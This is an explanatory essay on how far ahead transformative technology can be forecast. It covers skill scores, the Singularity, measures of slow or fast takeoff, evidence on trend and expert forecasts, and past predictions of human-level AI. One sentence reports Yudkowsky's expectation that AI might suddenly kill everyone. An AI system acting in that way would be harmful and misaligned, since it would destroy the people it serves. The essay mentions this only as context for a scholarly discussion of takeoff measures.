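# How far ahead transformative technology can be forecast, and what this implies about slow or fast takeoff

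## What a foresight horizon is and what takeoff means

A transformative technology is one that changes society about as much as farming or industry did. Most recent writers have artificial intelligence in mind, and they disagree about how far ahead anyone can forecast such a technology. They also disagree about takeoff, the passage from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far beyond any person, which some expect to last decades and others a few hours. A takeoff lasting hours would leave no time to correct a bad forecast, so the speed of takeoff matters more if foresight is poor. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because writers use "horizon", "Singularity", "slow" and "fast" in different senses.

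### The foresight horizon

Weather forecasting has the clearest definition of a foresight horizon. Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the event it is about, so a forecast issued on Monday for Thursday has a lead time of three days. Forecasts get worse as lead time grows, until they are no better than a rule that needs no insight. For weather, that rule is usually climatology, the spread of conditions in past years at the same place and season. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) defines the horizon as the lead time at which forecasts stop beating climatology. In a year of forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF, the horizon was 16 to 23 days for conditions at a single point and moment, and considerably longer for averages over a region or period.

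The foresight horizon for any kind of forecast is the longest lead time at which those forecasts still beat a simple baseline, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". It is defined only for a specific question, baseline and required accuracy.

How far ahead we can forecast depends on what we are forecasting. NASA's *Five Millennium Catalog of Solar Eclipses* lists a total eclipse for 16 July 2903, with just over seven minutes of totality and a track 265 km wide. That century has 248 solar eclipses, so a person who knew only the average rate would give any particular day about a 0.7% chance of having one. The catalog's forecast is much better than that baseline, even almost nine centuries ahead. The winner of the 2032 US presidential election, two elections from now, is much harder to forecast. Nobody knows who the candidates will be, and it is hard to do much better than giving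 each of the two main parties an even chance. US law already sets the date of that election, 2 November, so a forecast of the date is pretty safe.

Eclipse forecasts also have a weakness, because the Earth's rotation is slowing somewhat irregularly. Espenak and Meeus's *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses*, which accompanies the catalogue, estimates that by the year 3000 the accumulated uncertainty will be about half an hour (a standard error of 1,885 seconds). An error of that size would shift an eclipse's track 7.9 degrees of longitude east or west, or nearly 900 km at the equator. Even the calendar date of the 2903 eclipse is uncertain. It falls on 16 July by the uniform clock that astronomers use for orbits, but by a clock that follows the Earth's rotation, the best estimate is 80 seconds before the end of 15 July. Whether there will be an eclipse that week is therefore well inside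 the foresight horizon, but its exact track is not.

Totals are often easier to forecast than their parts. In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) simulated a community of competing, evolving species and forecast it with a model that left out evolution. Forecasts of the community's total biomass stayed useful for longer than forecasts of the population of a single species. I would not conclude much from a simulated ecosystem, but technology shows a similar pattern, in that it is easier to foresee that computing will get cheaper than which company will make it cheaper.

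When people state a foresight horizon, they leave out the baseline more often than the question. Suppose that in 1995 someone forecast that computers would be far faster in 2005. That is ten years of successful foresight if the baseline is no change, but it may be none if the baseline is that the trend continues, because anyone could have made the same forecast by extending a chart of past chip speeds.

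Then there is accuracy. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, point out that a temperature forecast with a 2°C margin of error may suit the general public and be useless to a farmer whose crop dies at a precise temperature. The farmer's horizon is shorter, though the forecasts are identical. They turn the comparison with a baseline into a skill score:

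skill at lead time *t* = 1 − (error of the forecasts at *t*) / (error of the baseline at *t*)

A skill score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were as accurate as the baseline, and a negative score means they were less accurate. The foresight horizon is the lead time at which skill drops below zero, or below a higher threshold if the forecasts need to be more than slightly better than the baseline to be useful.

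A single specific forecast can have skill well below zero. Far enough ahead, such a forecast of the weather amounts to a random draw from the climate. If σ² is the variance of the weather around its long-run average, always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of σ². A random draw gives 2σ², because the forecast and the outcome both vary around the average, so its skill is 1 − 2σ²/σ² = −1. Buizza and Leutbecher therefore scored ensembles, in which forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and read the spread of results as probabilities. As lead time grows, a good ensemble widens toward the long-run distribution of the weather. The equivalent for technology is a probability distribution over dates. A forecaster who gives only one date can be past the horizon at a lead time where a forecaster who gives a distribution is still within it.

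Wesselkamp and colleagues also distinguish the horizon that forecasters actually reach from the one they could reach in principle. They measure the actual horizon by comparing forecasts with what happened. To estimate the potential horizon, they assume the model is perfect, run it from slightly different starting states and see how long the results stay close. No model of technological progress is good enough for this, which is one reason why claims about what nobody could ever foresee are much harder to test than claims about what people have failed to foresee.

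(The "time horizon" in AI benchmarks is something else, the length of task that a model can finish, and has nothing to do with lead time.)

### Arrival, transition, aftermath

We can ask at least three questions about a future technology: when it will arrive, how the transition will unfold, and what the world will be like afterwards. Each can have its own foresight horizon. Someone might be fairly sure that cheap fusion power would lower electricity prices but have no idea whether it will arrive in 2040 or 2140. Many writers on smarter-than-human AI have instead had a rough date for its arrival but no idea what would follow.

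The idea of the Singularity grew out of that blank. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is one sentence in a long obituary and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

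In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

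In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) joined the two ideas and popularized the word "singularity". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The Singularity in this sense is the expected transition in which smarter-than-human intelligence takes over driving progress.

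Vinge claimed to see much further ahead on some of the three questions than on others. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a horizon of up to 37 years. He expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought the triggering event would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He claimed almost no foresight about the world a month or two after that event, because he thought we could not model minds greater than our own. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

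In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) gave two reasons for the term "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing has to become infinite there. The graph of |x|, for example, falls steadily to zero and then turns sharply upward, so a person who had seen only the left half would extend it the wrong way. In physics, the word suggests a place where the rules change, so that what lies beyond is harder to know than what came before. Later authors have emphasized different parts of this meaning. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, lists versions based on accelerating progress, on self-improvement and on the unknowability of superhuman minds, and adds that alignment researchers now seldom use the term. Avoiding it seems wise, because readers have to work out whether an author means speed or unpredictability, and evidence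 for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### Measures of takeoff speed

Vinge's talk also distinguishes between soft and hard takeoff, a contrast most people still start from. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may argue about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff lasts perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. Vinge saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake.

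Other authors use different cutoffs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into three classes, which the research group AI Impacts summarises as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, describes a takeoff over months or years as slow. A three-year takeoff is therefore soft for Vinge, moderate for Bostrom and slow for CeSIA. A workable split is to call a takeoff slow if it lasts years or decades and fast if it lasts hours to months, and to state the duration whenever an author gives one.

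There is no agreed point from which to start measuring any of these thresholds. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which doesn't require identifying the first human-level machine. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, while an economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years.

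"Slow" is a strange word for the growth Christiano expects. His essay *Hyperbolic growth* sketches a future in which successive doublings of output take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and then half a year, with the 10-year doubling ending in 2035 and the 1-year doubling in 2043. This counts as a slow takeoff because output more than doubles in the four years from 2038 to 2042, before the one-year doubling begins. It is also a singularity in the older, mathematical sense. If every doubling took exactly half as long as the one before, the times would add up to 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 years, and output would pass every finite level by a fixed date, though a real economy would run into some limit first.

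AI Impacts looked for precedents by extending the test to periods of any length. It searched for cases where world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two likely cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, so by this standard it was slow. Two cases is a small sample, and figures for world output in 4000 BC are very rough.

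Output may also be the wrong thing to watch. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* separates the part of the economy that AI drives from the rest, and notes that AI could improve gradually for a long time while its part was too small to move the total. As an invented example, suppose AI is one twenty-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows 3%. World output rises by only 14% over the first three years, then by 42% in the fourth, and almost quadruples in the fifth. The rise over the first four years is 63%, so no four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling begins. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

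Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, has a more drastic objection. He mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. In that scenario, output never doubles within four years or within one, so the test gives no result. Christiano's measure works only if powerful AI affects the economy before it is powerful enough to make the economy irrelevant, and whether it will is a large part of their disagreement.

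### Fast, discontinuous and unexpected

The speed and continuity of a takeoff are properties of the event, but whether it is unexpected also depends on the forecaster. The takeoff in the invented economy was fast. It was not discontinuous, if a discontinuity means a jump well above the earlier trend, because AI output never left its trend. An analyst who plotted AI output on a logarithmic scale would have seen a straight line and could have named the year of the upheaval in advance. An analyst who followed only world output would have had little evidence of it until the fourth year.

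The other combinations are possible too. A solar eclipse darkens the sky within moments, but anyone with an almanac can predict it. AI could jump to human level through one unforeseen discovery and then take thirty years to get much further, which would be a discontinuity followed by a slow takeoff. Progress can also be smooth but unpredictable, if the rate at which researchers find improvements drifts up and down.

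*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says that people hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that advanced AI is a long way off. The essay tentatively argues the reverse. If progress is smooth, useful AI tools appear early and help to build the next ones, so takeoff may finish sooner. One commenter gives an example of a takeoff that is far off but short. Suppose that the first transformative AI needs 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train, and superhuman AI needs 10³⁴. Both might be decades away because so much computation is out of reach. But the second needs only about three times as much as the first, and developers could close that gap in a year without any sudden jump in progress. Another commenter prefers the terms "months-long takeoff" and "years-long takeoff".

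Vinge's hard takeoff combines two of these properties, since it is very short and has no obvious precursors, but a takeoff can have one without the other. A 100-hour takeoff that governments had expected for ten years would still be alarming, but they could have prepared for it, so it would be a different problem from an unexpected takeoff of the same length.

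## How forecasts lose accuracy as they reach further ahead

Many technologies get cheaper or better by a fairly steady percentage a year, with good and bad years around the average. For these technologies, we can use simple arithmetic to work out how quickly forecasts should get worse, then compare the result with how real forecasts have turned out.

### Extending a noisy trend

When performance grows by a steady percentage, its natural logarithm follows a straight line. In a random walk with drift, this logarithm rises each year by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock that averages zero and has standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so the technology doesn't catch up after a bad year, and the next year's growth starts from the level it reached.

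To forecast t years ahead, a forecaster takes today's value and adds t years of drift. By then t new shocks will have arrived that nobody could have known about. The variances of independent shocks add up, so these contribute K²t to the variance of the error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift, by averaging the yearly changes over the past m years. That average has a variance of K²/m, and any mistake in it counts t times over, which contributes another K²t²/m. So:

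variance of the forecast error at lead time *t* = K²(t + t²/m)

Suppose a technology improves by about 10% a year, give or take 15%, and has a 20-year record, so that μ = 0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 20. Five years ahead, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.15 × √6.25, or about 0.38. Twenty years ahead, it is 0.15 × √40, or about 0.95. We can convert these into errors in dates by dividing by the drift, μ. If performance is 0.38 below the forecast and gains 0.10 a year, it will cross a given threshold almost four years late. At 20 years, the typical error in the date is about nine and a half years.

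| Lead time | Standard deviation of error (log units) | Same error in years | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 5 years | 0.38 | 3.8 | 0.61 |
| 10 years | 0.58 | 5.8 | 0.72 |
| 20 years | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.80 |
| 40 years | 1.64 | 16.4 | 0.84 |

A 20-year trend forecast is typically off by nine and a half years, but it is still much more accurate than assuming no change. A no-change forecast has no error from estimating the slope but misses all of the drift, so its mean squared error is (μt)² + K²t. At 20 years that is 4.45, against 0.90 for the trend. The last column of the table converts these squared errors into the skill score defined earlier, where 1 is perfect. Skill rises with lead time even though the trend forecasts get worse, because the no-change baseline gets worse faster.

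In this model the trend beats "no change" at every lead time, provided that μ is larger than K/√m, here about 0.034. Against that baseline there is no foresight horizon at all. Against "the trend continues", skill is zero from the first year. And for a planner who needs the typical error in the date to stay under five years, the horizon is about eight years. All three answers concern the same forecasts of the same technology. (If the technology improved by only 2% a year, with the same noise and the same 20-year record, extending the trend would do worse than assuming no change, at any lead time.)

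A longer historical record improves forecasts only to a limited extent. The two parts of the error are equal when the lead time equals the length of the record, so with a 20-year record, future shocks cause most of the error in forecasts less than 20 years ahead. Even an infinitely long record would only reduce the error of a 20-year forecast from 0.95 to 0.67.

In chaotic systems such as the weather, forecasts lose accuracy differently because small errors multiply. If, for illustration, the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, it grows about 180-fold between day 5 and day 20. The error in the technology example grows only two and a half times between year 5 and year 20. At that doubling rate, a meteorologist who halves the error in the starting measurements gains just two more days of useful forecasts. The error stops growing when the forecast is about as wrong as a random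 draw from the climate, so there is a fairly sharp limit to how far ahead weather forecasts are useful. A noisy trend has no stable long-run range to return to, so its errors keep growing gradually. Better instruments can improve a weather forecast, but they can't reduce the error that future shocks add to a forecast of a noisy trend.

### A test on 53 technologies

All of this assumes that technologies behave like random walks with a stable drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the assumption on yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they picked a past year, estimated the drift and noise from only the five yearly changes up to that point, and forecast the cost in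 every later year on record. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process, which produced 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated noise so that they could pool errors across technologies.

The squared errors grew with lead time roughly in proportion to t + t²/m, as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that the shocks aren't independent, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at lead times from 3 to 20 years. At one and two years, the predicted errors were a little low, though within the margin of error.

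They chose a carry-over of 63% because it gave the best fit. When they estimated it from the individual cost records, the weighted average was only 25%, which a statistical test rejected as too low to explain the errors. These estimates are poor because many of the records are just 15 or 20 years long. The match is therefore good evidence that the formula captures how errors grow with lead time, but weaker evidence that it predicts their size. The correction raises the typical date error in the example from about 4 years to 5 at a lead time of five years, and from 9.5 years to 13 at a lead time of 20. Even so, the trend still forecasts clearly better than assuming no change.

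Farmer and Lafond also found that drifts were stable enough for older data to improve forecasts. As they lengthened the record behind each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they would if the drift were constant. At lead times beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to test this.

They then used the method on solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 with noise of 0.15, the same values as in the example above. Panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. If the trend continued, they would cost about 15 cents per watt in 2030, but the forecast gave a roughly 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013. A single-number forecast would have left out that chance, which would matter to someone deciding whether to build a coal plant.

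The data suggest that dates are only slightly easier to forecast for technologies that improve faster. A shock of a given size delays a faster technology by less time, but faster technologies are also noisier. A straight-line fit gives K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement. Using this fit and a 20-year record, the simple formula gives a typical date error at a lead time of 20 years of about six years for a technology that improves by 10% a year and five years for one that improves by 50%.

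The 53 technologies are a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond chose them using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They dropped nuclear power, for example, because its costs rose. Expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were also too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Nearly three quarters of the 53 are industrial chemicals and metals, and all of them already existed and had a price, so the results don't apply to inventions that can't be predicted from an existing trend.

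*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later compared forecasts from the generalised Moore's law above, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to the total amount ever produced. It reports that in the vast majority of cases the errors of the two methods had the same sign and a similar size. So if both methods give the same date for a milestone, that is only weak confirmation, because when one is wrong the other usually is too.

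### Experts over 25 years

Most questions about the future have no price series to consult, so people answer them by judgement. Many people believe that experts do no better than chance when forecasting more than about five years ahead. This belief usually traces back to *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected thousands of forecasts from specialists in politics and economics.

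Tetlock's book could not have shown that long-range forecasts do no better than chance. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that the book's "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead, and that only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock wrote it. Accuracy fell *toward* chance over five years, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from hearing the claim. Tetlock did find that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields and often struggled to beat simple extrapolation, both of which are much harder tests than chance.

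Tetlock had also asked a few people for longer forecasts, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities that various events would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups considered which of 21 countries or other actors would officially declare a nuclear weapon and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the second counted as experts on borders.

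The measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Tetlock and colleagues also used two baselines that are harder to beat. One gives every change a probability of zero, and the other gives every country the frequency with which such changes happened over the period, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

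| Questions | Lead time | Experts | Non-experts | "No change" | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts averaged 0.034 over all three lead times and the non-experts 0.057. The experts had no advantage over "no change" at five years, when almost nothing had changed yet, but a large one at 10 and 25 years. As with the noisy trend, errors grew with lead time, but so did skill against "no change". At 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts.

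One forecaster's notes from 1997 suggest that this wasn't pure luck. The forecaster named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about, wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and put North Korea five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

Experts did no better than non-experts on borders, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, a difference well within the noise. Both groups still beat the baselines, though at 25 years they only narrowly beat the one built from true frequencies. Their errors also grew faster with lead time, by about 0.005 a year against 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues describe this as 2.5 times faster, but both figures are rounded to one digit, so the true ratio could be anything from about 1.8 to 3.7. Building a bomb takes years of visible preparation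 and follows well-understood engineering, whereas the science of why borders move is much less developed.

So the belief about five years is wrong as a general statement, since forecasters did much better than chance on these questions at 25 years, and also beat better baselines. The evidence doesn't support much more than that. The nuclear result depends on three countries. Five of the 42 country questions came true over 25 years, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, in both the 1988 and 1997 groups. The significance tests count 126 combinations of country and lead time as separate observations, though the same few countries recur and every 25-year period contains the 10-year one. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could only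 answer in steps of 10%. As a result, 65% of all the probabilities were zero.

The scores also reflect only one course of history. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave a 5% chance of someone using nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. Had there been a nuclear war before 2007, the experts would have scored worse on those questions, and we can't tell from the data whether their lower estimate reflected better judgment or luck. Their lead on the proliferation questions seems less dependent on luck, because they would still be ahead if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and even if Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had too.

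Forecasting far ahead is difficult partly because probabilities compound over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance is 19% over ten years and about 41% over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). People who gave a chance of 10% or more for the first five years tended to raise it too little for longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to compounding correctly. Averaging many people's forecasts also helped, especially at 25 years.

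Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them. The extended curves put forecasts about borders level with a coin flip just after 50 years, while the proliferation experts' forecasts remain better than a coin flip even at 100. Three lead times are little data for extrapolating that far. A coin flip is also an easy baseline to beat when events are rare. At 25 years, forecasting that nothing would change scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons and 0.23 on borders, both better than the coin flip's 0.25.

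### Old forecasts of new technology

The evidence on forecasts of new technology comes mostly from researchers who collected old predictions and checked them. Their results differ widely. Muehlhauser reviewed this literature to find out how far to trust long-range forecasts, and concluded that it is hard to learn much from it. He says the old forecasts are often too vague to judge, forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and there is usually no baseline for comparison. These problems affect some of the three best-known studies more than others.

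Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine features of a forecast that might affect its accuracy, including its method and the field of technology. Only method and lead time made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short lead times did better than long ones. About 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at lead times of up to ten years, and 14% at 11 years or more. Forecasts from experts were the most accurate about whether an event would happen at all, and quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when it would happen.

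The drop from 38% to 14% suggests a foresight horizon at around ten years, though a good deal depends on how success was defined. A forecast counted as right if the event occurred within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date, so a five-year forecast could be off by a year and a half and a 20-year forecast by six years. Because this allowance grows in proportion to lead time, while the error of a noisy trend grows more slowly, long forecasts should pass the test more often than short ones. For the technology in the earlier example, with the correction for carry-over, a forecaster who extended the trend would succeed about 24% of the time at five years and 36% at 20.

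Accumulated noise on a steady trend therefore can't explain the drop. A better guess is that many of the long-range forecasts were about things that never happened, or that people pick more adventurous subjects when they write about the distant future. If the second is right, the 14% partly reflects which subjects people chose. The choice of subject may also help explain the success of quantitative methods, since people can only extend a trend that already exists, and subjects with such trends may be easier to forecast. Muehlhauser says that studies of this kind are seldom designed to show what caused the differences in accuracy.

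Vagueness was a problem for this line of research from the start. Carie Mullins, one of the team, ran a larger round of the work for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but could verify only 1,055 of them, fewer than half. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess. But working out what a random guess would be for an open-ended statement about robots or satellites takes a lot of assumptions, and Muehlhauser says he doesn't find Fye and colleagues' random-guess models convincing.

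Kott and Perconti (2018) report much more favourable results in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then judged how far each statement had come true, with partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

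Muehlhauser's objections apply more strongly to this study. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess and reworded the rest for clarity. They turned a claim that something might be possible by 2020 if research went well into a flat statement that it would be available by then. This makes the statements easier to judge, but it removes whatever the forecasters had said about their confidence, so we can't tell whether they knew which of their forecasts were shaky. The study also has no baseline, because nobody asked ordinary officers to make forecasts on the same list. Armies were already working on drones and precision-guided shells in the 1990s, so an ordinary officer might have scored 0.6 or 0.7.

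Kott and Perconti raise another problem with their method, which they consider more serious than the vagueness. They checked only things that someone had predicted and did not count important technologies that no forecaster on their list foresaw, so a forecaster could get a perfect score while missing every important technology.

The gap between 76% and 14% comes partly from different scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as right if, by 2020, a tested system existed in any technologically developed country, or was on sale or in experimental use. Suppose a 1996 forecast said a technology would arrive in 2020, and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely true. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because their rule required the technology to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. Whether a forecast that is 15 years off counts as a success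 depends on what it was for. A research manager deciding what to fund might be happy with it, but anyone who had planned to be ready in 2020 would not.

The oldest of the three cases is *The Year 2000*, which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate these forecasts, and about 45% were rated accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap worldwide communication. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributes this difference to the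 costs of computing and communication, which were already falling steadily in 1967 and so gave Kahn and Wiener a trend to extend. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference between information and physical technologies.

Kahn and Wiener, unusually, left some evidence of how confident they were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each of their 100 innovations was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to come true. He supports this reading with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the items on the main list should all have been above 83%.

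If Kahn and Wiener meant that each of their 100 forecasts had a 90% chance of coming true, they were badly overconfident, because only 45 did. Their Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time, even though some of the forecasts were striking successes 33 years ahead. Muehlhauser allows that "a great likelihood" may have meant 65–90%, but they would still have been overconfident. There is no poll of other experts from 1967, so nobody knows how surprising the 45 successes were. If most engineers of the day would have guessed only 20 of them, Kahn and Wiener showed real foresight despite their overconfidence.

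Vague wording made these forecasts hard to judge as well. The panel disagreed most about items such as new techniques for keeping fit, which almost anything could satisfy. Among other old forecasts, Muehlhauser contrasts one from 1964, that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with one from 1980, that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The population forecast is easy to check, but some precise forecasts are not. Checking another from 1980, that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, requires deciding what counts as a city and finding figures for the right year.

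| Forecasts | Lead time | Share judged right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | up to 10 years | 38–39% | Event within 30% of the lead time either side of the predicted date |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | 14% | The same |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | 76% (average, with partial credit) | A tested system exists by 2020, even if it came early |
| Albright | 33 years | about 45% | Average rating from a panel of eight |

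The table shows no steady decline in accuracy with lead time, but its rows shouldn't be used to plot a trend because each has different subjects and a different standard of success. Only Fye and colleagues compared lead times within a single study, and they found that accuracy fell as lead time increased. The finding that forecasts about information technology were more accurate is better supported, since it appeared in all three studies, with different forecasters and different judges.

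Muehlhauser commissioned a study to get a better answer. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) aimed to verify at least 400 long-range forecasts and see which methods and fields did best. Muehlhauser found these results hard to learn from too, for some of the same reasons. As of 2019, he knew of no study without these defects that covered a large and reasonably varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

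Tetlock's 25-year results have since met several of his demands, with precise questions, stated probabilities and proper baselines, but they cover only two narrow subjects in politics. Farmer and Lafond meet them only for costs that have been recorded for years. Most forecasts of advanced AI predict that a particular new capability will arrive by a particular date, and neither source covers forecasts of that kind. For those, the old record is mainly a reason not to be 90% sure.

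## How well the arrival of advanced AI has been forecast

People have put dates on human-level AI since at least the 1960s, and a few of those dates have passed. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century, but none did. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to reach human level by 2010, which was also wrong. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040.

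The other well-known dates have not yet passed. Vinge's range ends in 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, and in 2005 he predicted the Singularity for 2045. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In 2020 the analyst Ajeya Cotra published a median of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

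| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, probably by 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human level on supercomputers by 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open, and right about the years before 2005 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human level by 2029 | Open |
| Legg | 2001 | Even odds of human level by 2028 | Open |
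| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Cotra | 2020 | Even odds of transformative AI by 2050 | Open |

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg used roughly the same method. They estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs, then extended the trend in computing power until machines could match it. Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and allowed for better algorithms. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes the record of this brain-based approach as surprisingly good compared with what most people at the time would probably have said. But we remember Kurzweil and Legg partly because their dates now look plausible, so a fair test would also include forecasters whose dates have been forgotten.

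### Is AI always twenty years away?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala came closest to such a test in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, from experts and non-experts, to check the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Over a third did put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which was the most common range.

The joke that advanced AI is always the same number of years away fits about a third of the predictions. Most people gave some other interval, and a few picked a date and stuck to it. Kurzweil's 2029 was 30 years away when he first gave it and is now about three years away. A more damaging finding was that the predictions gave no evidence that experts knew anything useful about timing. Experts' dates looked just like non-experts' dates, and both looked like the old predictions that had already failed.

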